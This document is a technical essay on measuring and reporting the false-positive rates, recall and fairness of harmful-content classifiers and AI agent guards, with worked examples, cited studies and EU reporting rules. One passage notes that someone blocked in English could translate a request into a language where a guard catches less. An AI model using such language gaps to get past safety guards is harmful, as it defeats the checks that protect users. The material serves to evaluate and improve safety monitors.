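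Some deployers use the same scores for several purposes, such as blocking, alerting and logging, and would have to reset many thresholds after every update. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* describes a way to avoid this by converting each release's raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. Applications can then keep their thresholds when the model changes. In a test on credit-card transactions, the actual rates on 139,315 legitimate transactions were 1.02%, 0.1005% and 0.0093%. This shows that the conversion is accurate for one model, but not how accurate it stays over a series of releases.

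This kind of recalibration can also hide a decline in detection quality. If a new release separates harmful from harmless text less well, its false-positive rate will still be on target after recalibration, and the decline will appear only as missed harm, which users rarely report. The paper therefore evaluates detection quality separately, comparing candidate models by their recall at a fixed false-positive rate. A deployer should make that comparison before switching versions, while it can still run the old one.

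## False positives concentrated in one language, group or kind of text

A classifier can meet its pooled false-positive budget even if a few users see false alarms often and the rest rarely do. Suppose 5% of a service's harmless prompts are in Portuguese and the rest are in English. If the classifier flags 10% of the Portuguese prompts and 0.53% of the English ones, its pooled rate is 1% (0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.53%), which meets a 1% budget. Of every 100,000 harmless prompts, it flags about 500 of the 5,000 in Portuguese and 500 of the 95,000 in English, so Portuguese prompts account for half of all false alarms and are flagged at 19 times the English rate. If errors were independent, someone who sent 20 harmless prompts in Portuguese would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 10% in English.

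A pooled false-positive budget b allows a false-positive rate of up to b/w on a kind of text that makes up a share w of the pool. With a 1% budget, the rate can reach 20% in a language with a 5% share. In a language with a 1% share, the classifier could flag every harmless message and still meet the budget.

False positives can also concentrate in one style of writing. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 43% of the false positives (2,470 of 5,707) across all ten models and three ways of choosing examples had the label "rude". When prompted with posts that the social network Bluesky had moderated, four open models flagged 21% to 55% of the random posts, while human annotators flagged 2.4%. Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6%.

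The prompts with examples described each label in only one sentence. The researchers' other prompts spelled out Bluesky's policy more fully, including an exemption for crude language that isn't an attack on anyone. With that fuller policy and no examples, Llama 4 flagged 6.7% of the random posts, compared with 23% and 49% for two of the example sets. If a classifier follows written instructions, a deployer should try clearer instructions before anything more expensive.

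### Telling a real disparity from an uneven test set

A gap in false-positive rates between two groups may only reflect which harmless texts the tester collected for each. At its stricter threshold, the classifier in the running example flags 0.33% of ordinary prompts and 7% of hard ones. If half of the Portuguese test prompts were hard but only a tenth of the English ones, the measured rates would be 3.7% and 1%, even if the classifier treated the two languages identically. A deployer can check for this by comparing the rates within each kind of text or, better still where possible, by running the same text with only the group or language changed.

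*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models on HateCheck, a suite of short test statements about seven groups, including women, Muslims and Black people. The suite has 421 templates with identical wording for every group, 96 of them harmless. On the whole suite, one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false positives on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group use about themselves), which the suite includes only for some groups.

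On the 96 shared templates, Wang and Song compared the error rate for each group with the average for the other six. The rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points higher, with an interval of 0.2 to 7.8, so the gap shrank by about half. The evidence for the remaining gap is weak, because four models and seven groups give 28 such comparisons, and one or two of the intervals would probably exclude zero by chance.

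The false positives on reclaimed slurs still matter, because the classifier will probably also flag these words on a service where people use them about themselves. The comparison with identical wording helps to explain a gap in false-positive rates, but the deployer can find out who is affected only by measuring the rates on the service's own mix of text. The study also defines its groups by who the text is about, and those people may not be the ones who wrote it.

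Even with the wording controlled, another model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. A deployer should therefore compare both recall and false positives across groups.

### Results by language

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and gambling harm. It flagged 4.3% of harmless messages written in Ukrainian (interval 2.1% to 8.7%) and 1.3% of those in English (0.7% to 2.4%). Although the intervals overlap, chance is probably not the whole explanation for the difference. Newcombe's method, a standard way to get an interval for the difference between two rates, gives about 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points.

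The type of message seems to matter more than the language. All seven false positives in Ukrainian were minimal-edit contrasts, which are harmful messages with only the harmful part removed. The service flagged 7 of 36 such contrasts in Ukrainian and 3 of 111 in English. On Ukrainian translations of English messages, its false-positive rate was 0.8%, and it flagged none of the 12 translated contrasts. Tuzhykov concludes that the difference more likely lies in the contrasts than in the language. That is plausible, but a service that flags 19% of Ukrainian contrasts would still flag none of 12 about 8% of the time. All the messages were synthetic, and the vendor had engaged the company that funded the study.

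Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, isolated the effect of language more cleanly, though not for text classifiers. Their guards judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe, given the user's request and the record of what the agent has done so far. They translated only the request and left everything else in the 1,220 test steps unchanged. The table gives some of the resulting changes in the false-positive rate, in percentage points:

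| Guard | Rate in English | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent 7B | 43.8% | −7.6 | −5.4 | −3.8 | −5.3 | −3.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.7 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 7.1% | +3.6 | +1.0 | +2.8 | −2.2 | +1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 | not run | not run |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

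Translation can move the false-positive rate in either direction. The largest changes, −7.6 and +5.0, are also the extremes for all the guards in the study. Some small guards missed more attacks instead, and one lost 7.4 points of recall in Amharic. On the original English steps, Gemini gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request, so its stability doesn't prove that it handles all five languages well.

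False positives are also concentrated in particular requests, which the averages don't show. The share of steps that TS-Guard blocked under one request rose from 12% to 92% when the request was in Turkish. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say their intervals are likely too narrow because the test has only 58 different requests. Most of these guards run at false-positive rates far above 1%. At a strict budget, the same shift in scores could multiply the false-positive rate by much more, as it can when a model changes version.

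### Changing the thresholds

A deployer who finds a real disparity can raise the common threshold, set a separate threshold for each group, cap each group's rate alongside the pooled budget, or retrain the classifier. The next table gives invented results for the first three in the Portuguese example, assuming that 5% of the harmful prompts are in Portuguese too:

| Response | Portuguese: false positives | Portuguese: recall | English: false positives | English: recall | Pooled false positives | Overall recall |
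|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% | 0.53% | 78% | 1% | 79% |
| Stricter common threshold | 2% | 65% | 0.05% | 50% | 0.15% | 51% |
| Separate thresholds, 1% each | 1% | 55% | 1% | 84% | 1% | 83% |
| Separate thresholds, 2% cap | 2% | 65% | 0.95% | 83% | 1% | 82% |

The simplest response is a stricter threshold for all languages, which works even if the service can't tell which language a prompt is in. But it lowers recall in every language. English recall falls from 78% to 50%, even though English prompts don't have the false-positive problem, and most of the false-positive budget goes unused.

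Separate thresholds avoid that waste, but the service has to identify the group before it classifies the message. Language is usually easy to identify, though less so in short or mixed-language messages. Race and religion are much harder, because a service often doesn't know them and may not be allowed to use them. Each group also needs its own calibration set, ideally with thousands of harmless examples. Attackers may also exploit differences between languages. If recall is only 55% in Portuguese, someone whose English request was blocked can translate it and try again. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest setting per-language thresholds or translating requests before the guard reads them, but they tested neither.

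A deployer can meet a cap with one threshold for everyone or with separate thresholds for each group. Under a 2% cap, a single threshold gives the results in the second row of the table, and separate thresholds give those in the last row, where Portuguese keeps ten more points of recall than it would at a 1% rate. A deployer can check a cap on a test sample labelled by group, without identifying the group of every live message, so caps can cover groups for which separate thresholds are impossible.

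A deployer who checks many false-positive caps will sometimes see a group exceed its cap by chance. Suppose 20 groups all have a true false-positive rate of 1%, and the deployer tests 500 harmless prompts from each. The chance that at least one group shows a measured rate of 2% or more is nearly 50%. The deployer should therefore retest that group on new prompts before changing a threshold.

None of these responses makes the classifier better at separating harmful from harmless text in Portuguese. At the same 1% false-positive rate, its recall is 55% in Portuguese, compared with 84% in English. Portuguese speakers would need a better classifier to get both few false alarms and good recall.

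### Retraining the classifier

Training a guard for one language takes a lot of labeling but can work well. Wróbel and colleagues built their Polish guard from 6,885 texts, which more than 1,500 volunteers rated over 60,000 times. On the same 3,000 user prompts as before, the current version raised 19 false alarms. HerBERT-PL-Guard, a Polish guard of the same size whose training data were partly translated, had a false-positive rate of 4.70%, or about 141 false alarms. The published precision figures imply that the two guards made almost the same number of correct flags (66 and 65, respectively), so a difference in strictness can't explain the gap. The comparison somewhat favors the new guard, because its developers ran the test and the two guards use different lists of harms.

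Retraining can also create a disparity. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, fine-tuning a guard raised its recall on requests that the chatbot would answer from 24% to 89% at a 1% false-positive budget on ordinary chats. But its flag rate on XSTest's safe prompts, which use alarming words innocently, rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. If such prompts made up 1% of a service's harmless traffic, they would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the pooled false-positive rate but account for about 9% of all false alarms at a 1% budget.

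The paper attributes these false positives to training data in which the harmful examples contained alarming words and the harmless ones didn't, so the guard learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of harm. To correct this, 1,350 hard benign prompts from OR-Bench were added to the training data. The false-positive rate on XSTest fell only to 8.3%, and average recall on 24 held-out harmful benchmarks dropped from 55% to 44%, its level before any fine-tuning.

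Another variant worked better, using training data that included harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing the scores of harmless text. It flagged 4.8% of the XSTest prompts, still twelve times the original guard's rate. Its recall was 88% on the requests the chatbot would answer and 52% on the unseen benchmarks.

### Equal rates or least total harm

A deployer who wants to treat groups equally can't usually equalize everything. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, a paper on predicting whether defendants will reoffend, used an identity that links a group's error rates, precision and prevalence:

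FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

The formula for the highest false-positive rate that allows a desired precision can be applied to each group separately. If prevalence differs between two groups, a classifier with the same recall and precision in both must have different false-positive rates, unless it raises no false alarms or catches no harmful messages. Suppose 0.5% of one group's messages and 2% of another's are harmful, and the classifier has 70% recall and 50% precision in both. It must flag 0.35% of the first group's harmless messages and 1.4% of the second's. If it instead flagged 0.4% of harmless messages in both groups, with the same recall, precision would be 47% in the first and 78% in the second.

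The identity doesn't explain every gap. In the Portuguese example, if 0.5% of prompts are harmful in both languages, about 43% of the English flags are correct but only 4% of the Portuguese ones. Precision would be equal only if about 7.6% of Portuguese prompts were harmful, 15 times the share in English. Before attributing the gap to prevalence, the deployer should measure prevalence in each language with labelers who know it well. Labelers who mistake slang for abuse would record false positives as correct flags and hide the disparity.

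The fairness argument for caps is that harmless users shouldn't bear a heavy burden because of the language they write in while other users get most of the benefit. The harm to a user may also grow faster than the false-positive rate. People can put up with having one in 200 harmless messages blocked, but a service that blocks one in ten is barely usable.

The opposing argument is that the language of a text doesn't change how bad a false alarm or a missed threat is, so the deployer should minimize the total harm from both. On this view, a cap is a mistake if it causes more harm than it prevents.

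In the example so far, the two arguments lead to the same conclusion. There are 100,000 harmless prompts and 500 harmful ones, of which 25 are in Portuguese. Introducing the 2% cap moves 400 false alarms from Portuguese to English, so the classifier misses about 6 more harmful prompts in Portuguese and catches about 24 more in English. The arguments would lead to different conclusions if harmful prompts were much more common in Portuguese. With 200 harmful prompts in Portuguese and the same number in English as before, the classifier would miss 50 more in Portuguese and still catch only 24 more in English. On a social platform, many of the victims of the missed messages would be Portuguese speakers, so the cap could hurt the group it is meant to protect.

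Caps on each group's false-positive rate seem easiest to justify when a flag blocks someone's message. They should probably be two or three times the pooled budget, which would rule out a rate of 10% without requiring every group to have the same rate. If a flag only triggers a second automatic check, total harm is the better guide.

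## Writing the deployment statement and choosing among summary measures

A deployer can put the figures from the running example into one table, so that readers don't combine numbers from different thresholds or different traffic. Only the language figure below is new. It assumes the deployer tested 1,000 harmless prompts in each of the service's main languages and that the classifier did worst in Portuguese, where it flagged 20 of the 1,000.

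| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Meaning of a flag | The service sends one user prompt to a human reviewer |
| Harmless pool | 9,000 ordinary and 1,000 hard test prompts, weighted 99% and 1% as in the service's traffic |
| False-positive budget | 1% of harmless prompts, because reviewers can check 2,000 flags a day |
| Threshold | The strictest score that lets through 100 of the 10,000 harmless test prompts as flags, fixed before measuring recall |
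| False-positive rate predicted for traffic | 0.4% (0.3% to 0.5%) |
| False-positive rate measured in traffic | 0.4%, based on 213 false flags in a random sample of 400 |
| Recall | 70% (66% to 74%) on 2,000 harmful test prompts: violence 85%, fraud 70%, self-harm 46% |
| Prevalence | 0.5% (0.40% to 0.67%), from 4,400 labeled prompts |
| Precision at that prevalence | 47% (36% to 61%) |
| Results per 100,000 prompts | 748 flags (350 correct, 398 false) and 150 missed harmful prompts |
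| Highest false-positive rates | 7% of hard benign prompts (5.5% to 8.8%), 2% of harmless prompts in Portuguese (1.2% to 3.1%) |

The predicted rate is well below the budget because the test set used to choose the threshold has ten times the service's share of hard prompts. The range for precision combines the extremes of prevalence and the false-positive rate with recall fixed at 70%, so it isn't a 95% interval. The table should also give the classifier's version and the test date, since an upgrade can change nearly every figure.

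In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) also recommend reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalence, in their case for systems that stop impersonation in voice and video calls. In their hypothetical example, a defense prevents 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions proceed. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks, 8.3% at 0.1% and 0.9% at 0.01%. A range that wide is little help in deciding how many reviewers to hire, and mainly shows that the deployer needs to measure prevalence. Ho and colleagues also suggest checking only high-value requests, such as large transfers, where attacks should be more common and precision therefore higher.

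### A version for non-specialists and a faulty one

Someone who doesn't work with classifiers could get the same information in a paragraph:

> About 500 of every 100,000 prompts sent to this service are harmful. The filter catches about 350 of them and misses about 150. It also flags about 400 harmless prompts, so slightly fewer than half of its flags are correct, though the share could be from just over a third to about three-fifths. A person reviews every flag. The filter misses more than half of the harmful prompts about self-harm. It flags about one in 300 ordinary harmless questions, but one in 14 harmless questions that sound dangerous and one in 50 harmless questions in Portuguese.

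Counts are safer than percentages here, because readers easily confuse the share of harmless prompts that the filter flags with the share of flags that are wrong. The next version makes that mistake and several others:

> Our classifier is 95% accurate (a). It catches 90% of harmful prompts (b) with a false-positive rate of 1% (c), so only one flag in a hundred is wrong (d). Its precision is 82% (e), and its low false-positive rate shows that it is fair to all our users (f).

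- (a) The 95% comes from a test set that is one-sixth harmful. On the real service, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate.
- (b) Recall is 90% only at the default threshold. At the threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate, it is 70%.
- (c) The sentence doesn't specify the harmless text. The rate is 1% on the test set, 0.4% in the service's traffic and 7% on hard prompts.
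- (d) The 1% is a share of harmless prompts. About 53% of flags are wrong.
- (e) This is test-set precision at the default threshold, where precision on the service would be 17%. It also contradicts (d), since 82% precision means that 18 flags in a hundred are wrong.
- (f) A pooled rate can't show this. The rate in Portuguese is five times the rate for all traffic.

### Predicted and measured precision

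Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, propose reporting performance three times: on a test set with equal classes, on one with the real class ratio, and in actual use. Their classifier searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel beneath the ocean surface and appear in about 5% of the images. Experts then check its detections. These are the precision figures for the old and new models:

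| Model | Equal classes | Real class ratio | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 79.4% | Not measured | 19.2% |
| New | 99.6% | 92.7% | 79.4% |

The old model's two figures use the same threshold, so the difference between them shows how misleading a balanced test can be. For the new model, the researchers calculated the second figure to predict the third, and had committed in advance to publishing the outcome. The prediction was 13 points too high. Recall also fell from 82.7% to 66.9%, below the 80% minimum they had set.

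Prevalence can't explain the shortfall, because about 19% of the images that experts reviewed contained waves, which should have raised precision above the prediction. The published counts imply that the new model flagged about 4% of the reviewed images without waves, compared with 0.34% in the test. Some of that gap probably arises because the review queue is weighted toward images that the model scores highly, so the wave-free images in it are harder than average. But an earlier check, on images reviewed after the test set was frozen, found a false-positive rate of 1.0% at the same threshold, so some of the decline is probably real.

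The method is good, but the third figure should come from a random sample of flags. In the running example, precision at the stricter threshold is 93% on the test set (1,400 of 1,500 flags), 47% after re-weighting, and 47% in the labeled sample (187 of 400).

### When each summary measure is useful

A full statement is too long for ranking twenty classifiers, so evaluators usually choose one number.

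| Measure | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at a fixed false-positive budget | The deployer knows how many false alarms it can handle | Says nothing about other budgets |
| F1 | Classifiers return only verdicts and the test has a realistic class ratio | Changes with the class ratio |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUROC) | Nobody knows yet how the classifier will be used | Gives little weight to strict thresholds |
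| Partial AUROC | The budget is somewhere in a known range | Depends on the range chosen |
| Average precision | Only the highest-scoring items matter | Changes with the class ratio and can favor some groups |
| Precision at fixed recall | A rule sets the minimum share of harm to catch | May require more reviews than the service can do |
| Expected cost | The deployer can say how many false alarms one miss is worth | Depends on that judgment and on prevalence |

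Choosing a threshold by F1 can lead to the wrong choice if the test set has a larger share of harmful text than the service does. On the invented test set, F1 is 0.86 at the default threshold and 0.80 at the stricter one. At the service's own prevalence and benign mix, the values are 0.29 and 0.56, so the order reverses.

F1 depends on prevalence, and averaging it over several datasets doesn't solve this. Artificial Analysis produced *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, which develops some of the guards tested. The comparison ranks guards by their average F1 on three datasets. About 7% of the prompts in one of them, ToxicChat, are toxic, while 44% of those in another, XSTest, are unsafe. A guard with 90% recall and a 4% false-positive rate on both would have an F1 of 0.74 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. The comparison also publishes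 recall and the share of safe content allowed separately, and acknowledges that F1 doesn't show where the errors come from.

Partial AUROC is easiest to understand as average recall over a range of budgets, which is the partial area divided by the width of the range. It is a sensible choice for a developer whose customers have different but similarly strict budgets. For the two versions of the invented classifier whose ROC curves cross, average recall between budgets of 0.5% and 1% is about 64% for the old version and 37% for the new one, while between 8% and 12% it is about 95% for both.

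Precision at fixed recall suits a service that must catch, say, 90% of a certain kind of harm and can hire enough reviewers to check everything the classifier flags. It requires setting the threshold on harmful examples, which are scarcer than harmless ones and may be less representative of what the service will receive. The satellite classifier's recall shows that a classifier can meet a minimum recall in testing and still fall below it in use.

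Expected cost weighs missed harmful prompts against false alarms. Per 100,000 prompts, the invented classifier raises 2,189 false alarms and misses 50 harmful prompts at its default threshold. At the stricter threshold, it raises 398 and misses 150. The default therefore avoids 100 misses but adds 1,791 false alarms, so it is better only if one miss is at least as bad as about 18 false alarms. This calculation assumes that every false alarm is equally bad, but the default would produce 2,639 flags a day for reviewers who can check 2,000, so some flags would go unread. A fixed false-positive budget handles such a limit better.

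### AUROC or average precision

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the rarity of positive items is not a good reason to prefer average precision to AUROC. They found 424 papers claiming that average precision is preferable when positives are rare, 167 of which cited no source for the claim.

Their argument starts by writing both measures as averages over thresholds t, with one threshold at the score of each harmful item:

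AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

average precision = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / flag rate(t)]

Here π is the harmful share of the test set, and the flag rate is the share of all items that score above t. AUROC weights false positives equally at every threshold. Average precision divides them by the flag rate, so they count for more at strict thresholds, where the classifier flags few items.

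Suppose the highest-scoring prompt is harmless and the next is harmful. Swapping them raises precision at the harmful prompt from 50% to 100%. Now suppose the 100th harmful prompt is in position 1,001, just below a harmless one. Swapping those two raises precision at the harmful prompt by only 0.01 percentage points. The first swap therefore improves average precision about 5,000 times as much as the second, but both improve AUROC by the same amount.

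McDermott and colleagues present this as a theorem for every ranking, which is slightly too strong. The gain from a swap is roughly the precision at that point divided by the position, so it can be larger further down the list if precision rises steeply. This happens, for example, when a ranking starts with ten harmless items, followed by 21 harmful ones, a harmless one and a harmful one. In ordinary rankings, precision falls as you move down the list, so the rule holds.

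They also warn that average precision can favor groups in which positive items are common, because those groups dominate the top of the ranking. In a simulation with two groups, 5% and 1% positive, they repeatedly generated 15 small random changes to a ranking and kept the best. Choosing by average precision lowered AUROC for the group with fewer positives, while choosing by AUROC raised it for both groups. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the tendency to favor the higher-prevalence group grew with the difference in prevalence.

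They recommend AUROC when the use is unknown, when misses are very harmful or when several groups must benefit equally. They recommend average precision when false positives are the more serious error and fairness between groups isn't a concern, such as when choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests.

Class imbalance alone doesn't settle the choice of summary measure. But a service with few reviewers can't lower its threshold just because misses are costly, so it cares mainly about the top of the ranking. False-positive rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, which is why AUROC barely moved when the large Mistral update cut recall at a 1% budget. For such a service, recall at the budget is a better measure than either area under the curve. It shares the fairness problem, though, because groups with more harmful prompts count for more in overall recall,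 so the statement needs separate figures for each group.

### Google DeepMind's weighted error

Some developers combine error rates from several kinds of text into one score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe classifiers that read the internal activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They use this score, where lower is better:

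weighted error = Σ wᵢ × error rateᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The score gives a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary harmless text ("overtriggering"), 5 to misses, and 2 to false positives on hard negatives, such as questions about a past security breach. The researchers choose each threshold to minimize this score on validation data, then use the same formula to compare classifiers on test data. The validation data contain no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 affects only the final comparison.

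These weights apply to rates, so the number of false alarms that counts as much as one miss depends on prevalence. One percentage point of overtriggering counts as much as ten points of recall. At a prevalence of 0.5%, that equates 995 false alarms with 50 misses per 100,000 prompts, so one miss counts as much as about 20 false alarms. At 0.01%, one miss counts as much as about 1,000.

A classifier can have nearly the same weighted error at two thresholds but make very different mistakes. The invented classifier's weighted error is (50 × 2% + 5 × 10% + 2 × 22%) / 57, or 3.4%, at the default threshold and 3.2% at the stricter one. Yet the default threshold produces more than five times as many false alarms, and the stricter one produces three times as many misses.

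In the Gemini results, a probe with a weighted error of 3.53% missed 87.9% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. It still ranked above a probe with a weighted error of 4.50%, which caught all of those attacks but flagged 6.5% of ordinary long prompts. Readers could not tell this from the weighted error alone, but Kramár and colleagues also publish every error rate.

The ranking also depends on the weights. The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then changed it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. With the new weights, the probe that missed most long attacks fell from third to ninth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they also tested as a prompted classifier, rose from eighth to first. Gemini's error rates were the same in both rankings because it has no adjustable threshold.

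A weighted score like this is useful inside a company that has to choose among many candidates (the researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points). The researchers also tried strict limits on false-positive rates, but found the resulting jumps in the score confusing. A weighted score avoids those jumps, but it lets good results on one kind of text cancel out very bad results on another, so a deployer should ask for the individual rates.

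### Current practice and the law

Developers often don't report how their defenses affect harmless traffic in a usable form. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* surveys six published defenses for AI systems that call external tools and finds no shared convention for reporting false positives. Three report a usable false-positive rate, but one gives it for particular thresholds, another for different underlying models, and the third for different sets of protections. Two report none, and the figures for the sixth describe its attack-testing software rather than the defense.

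The same paper shows that recall and false-positive rate can depend heavily on what counts as a flag. The defense it audits can allow a request, refuse it or refer it to a person. Without the optional language-model review, the defense has a recall of 94.77% and a false-positive rate of 11.70% if both refusals and referrals count as flags. If only refusals count, recall is 0.80% and the false-positive rate is 1.51%. The system referred 68.5% of all requests to a person, which can't be determined from either false-positive rate. The paper's checklist therefore includes the number of requests with each outcome, the referral rate and the precision of refusals. A deployment statement for such a system should give separate figures for refusals and referrals.

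Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish a report on content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated moderation, the report must describe it, state its precise purposes, give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and describe any safeguards, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Micro and small companies are exempt unless they run very large platforms.

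The largest services must report twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. Article 42 also requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language. Since July 2025, providers have had to use common templates, which include a section on automated moderation and its accuracy.

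The Act itself doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues, whose paper predates the templates, point out that the Act also doesn't specify the data or the correct labels to measure accuracy against. Taken literally, a requirement to report accuracy would allow a very uninformative report. At the stricter threshold, the invented classifier makes 548 errors per 100,000 prompts, so its provider could report an accuracy of 99.45% and an error rate of 0.55%, although the classifier misses 30% of harmful prompts and more than half of its flags are wrong.
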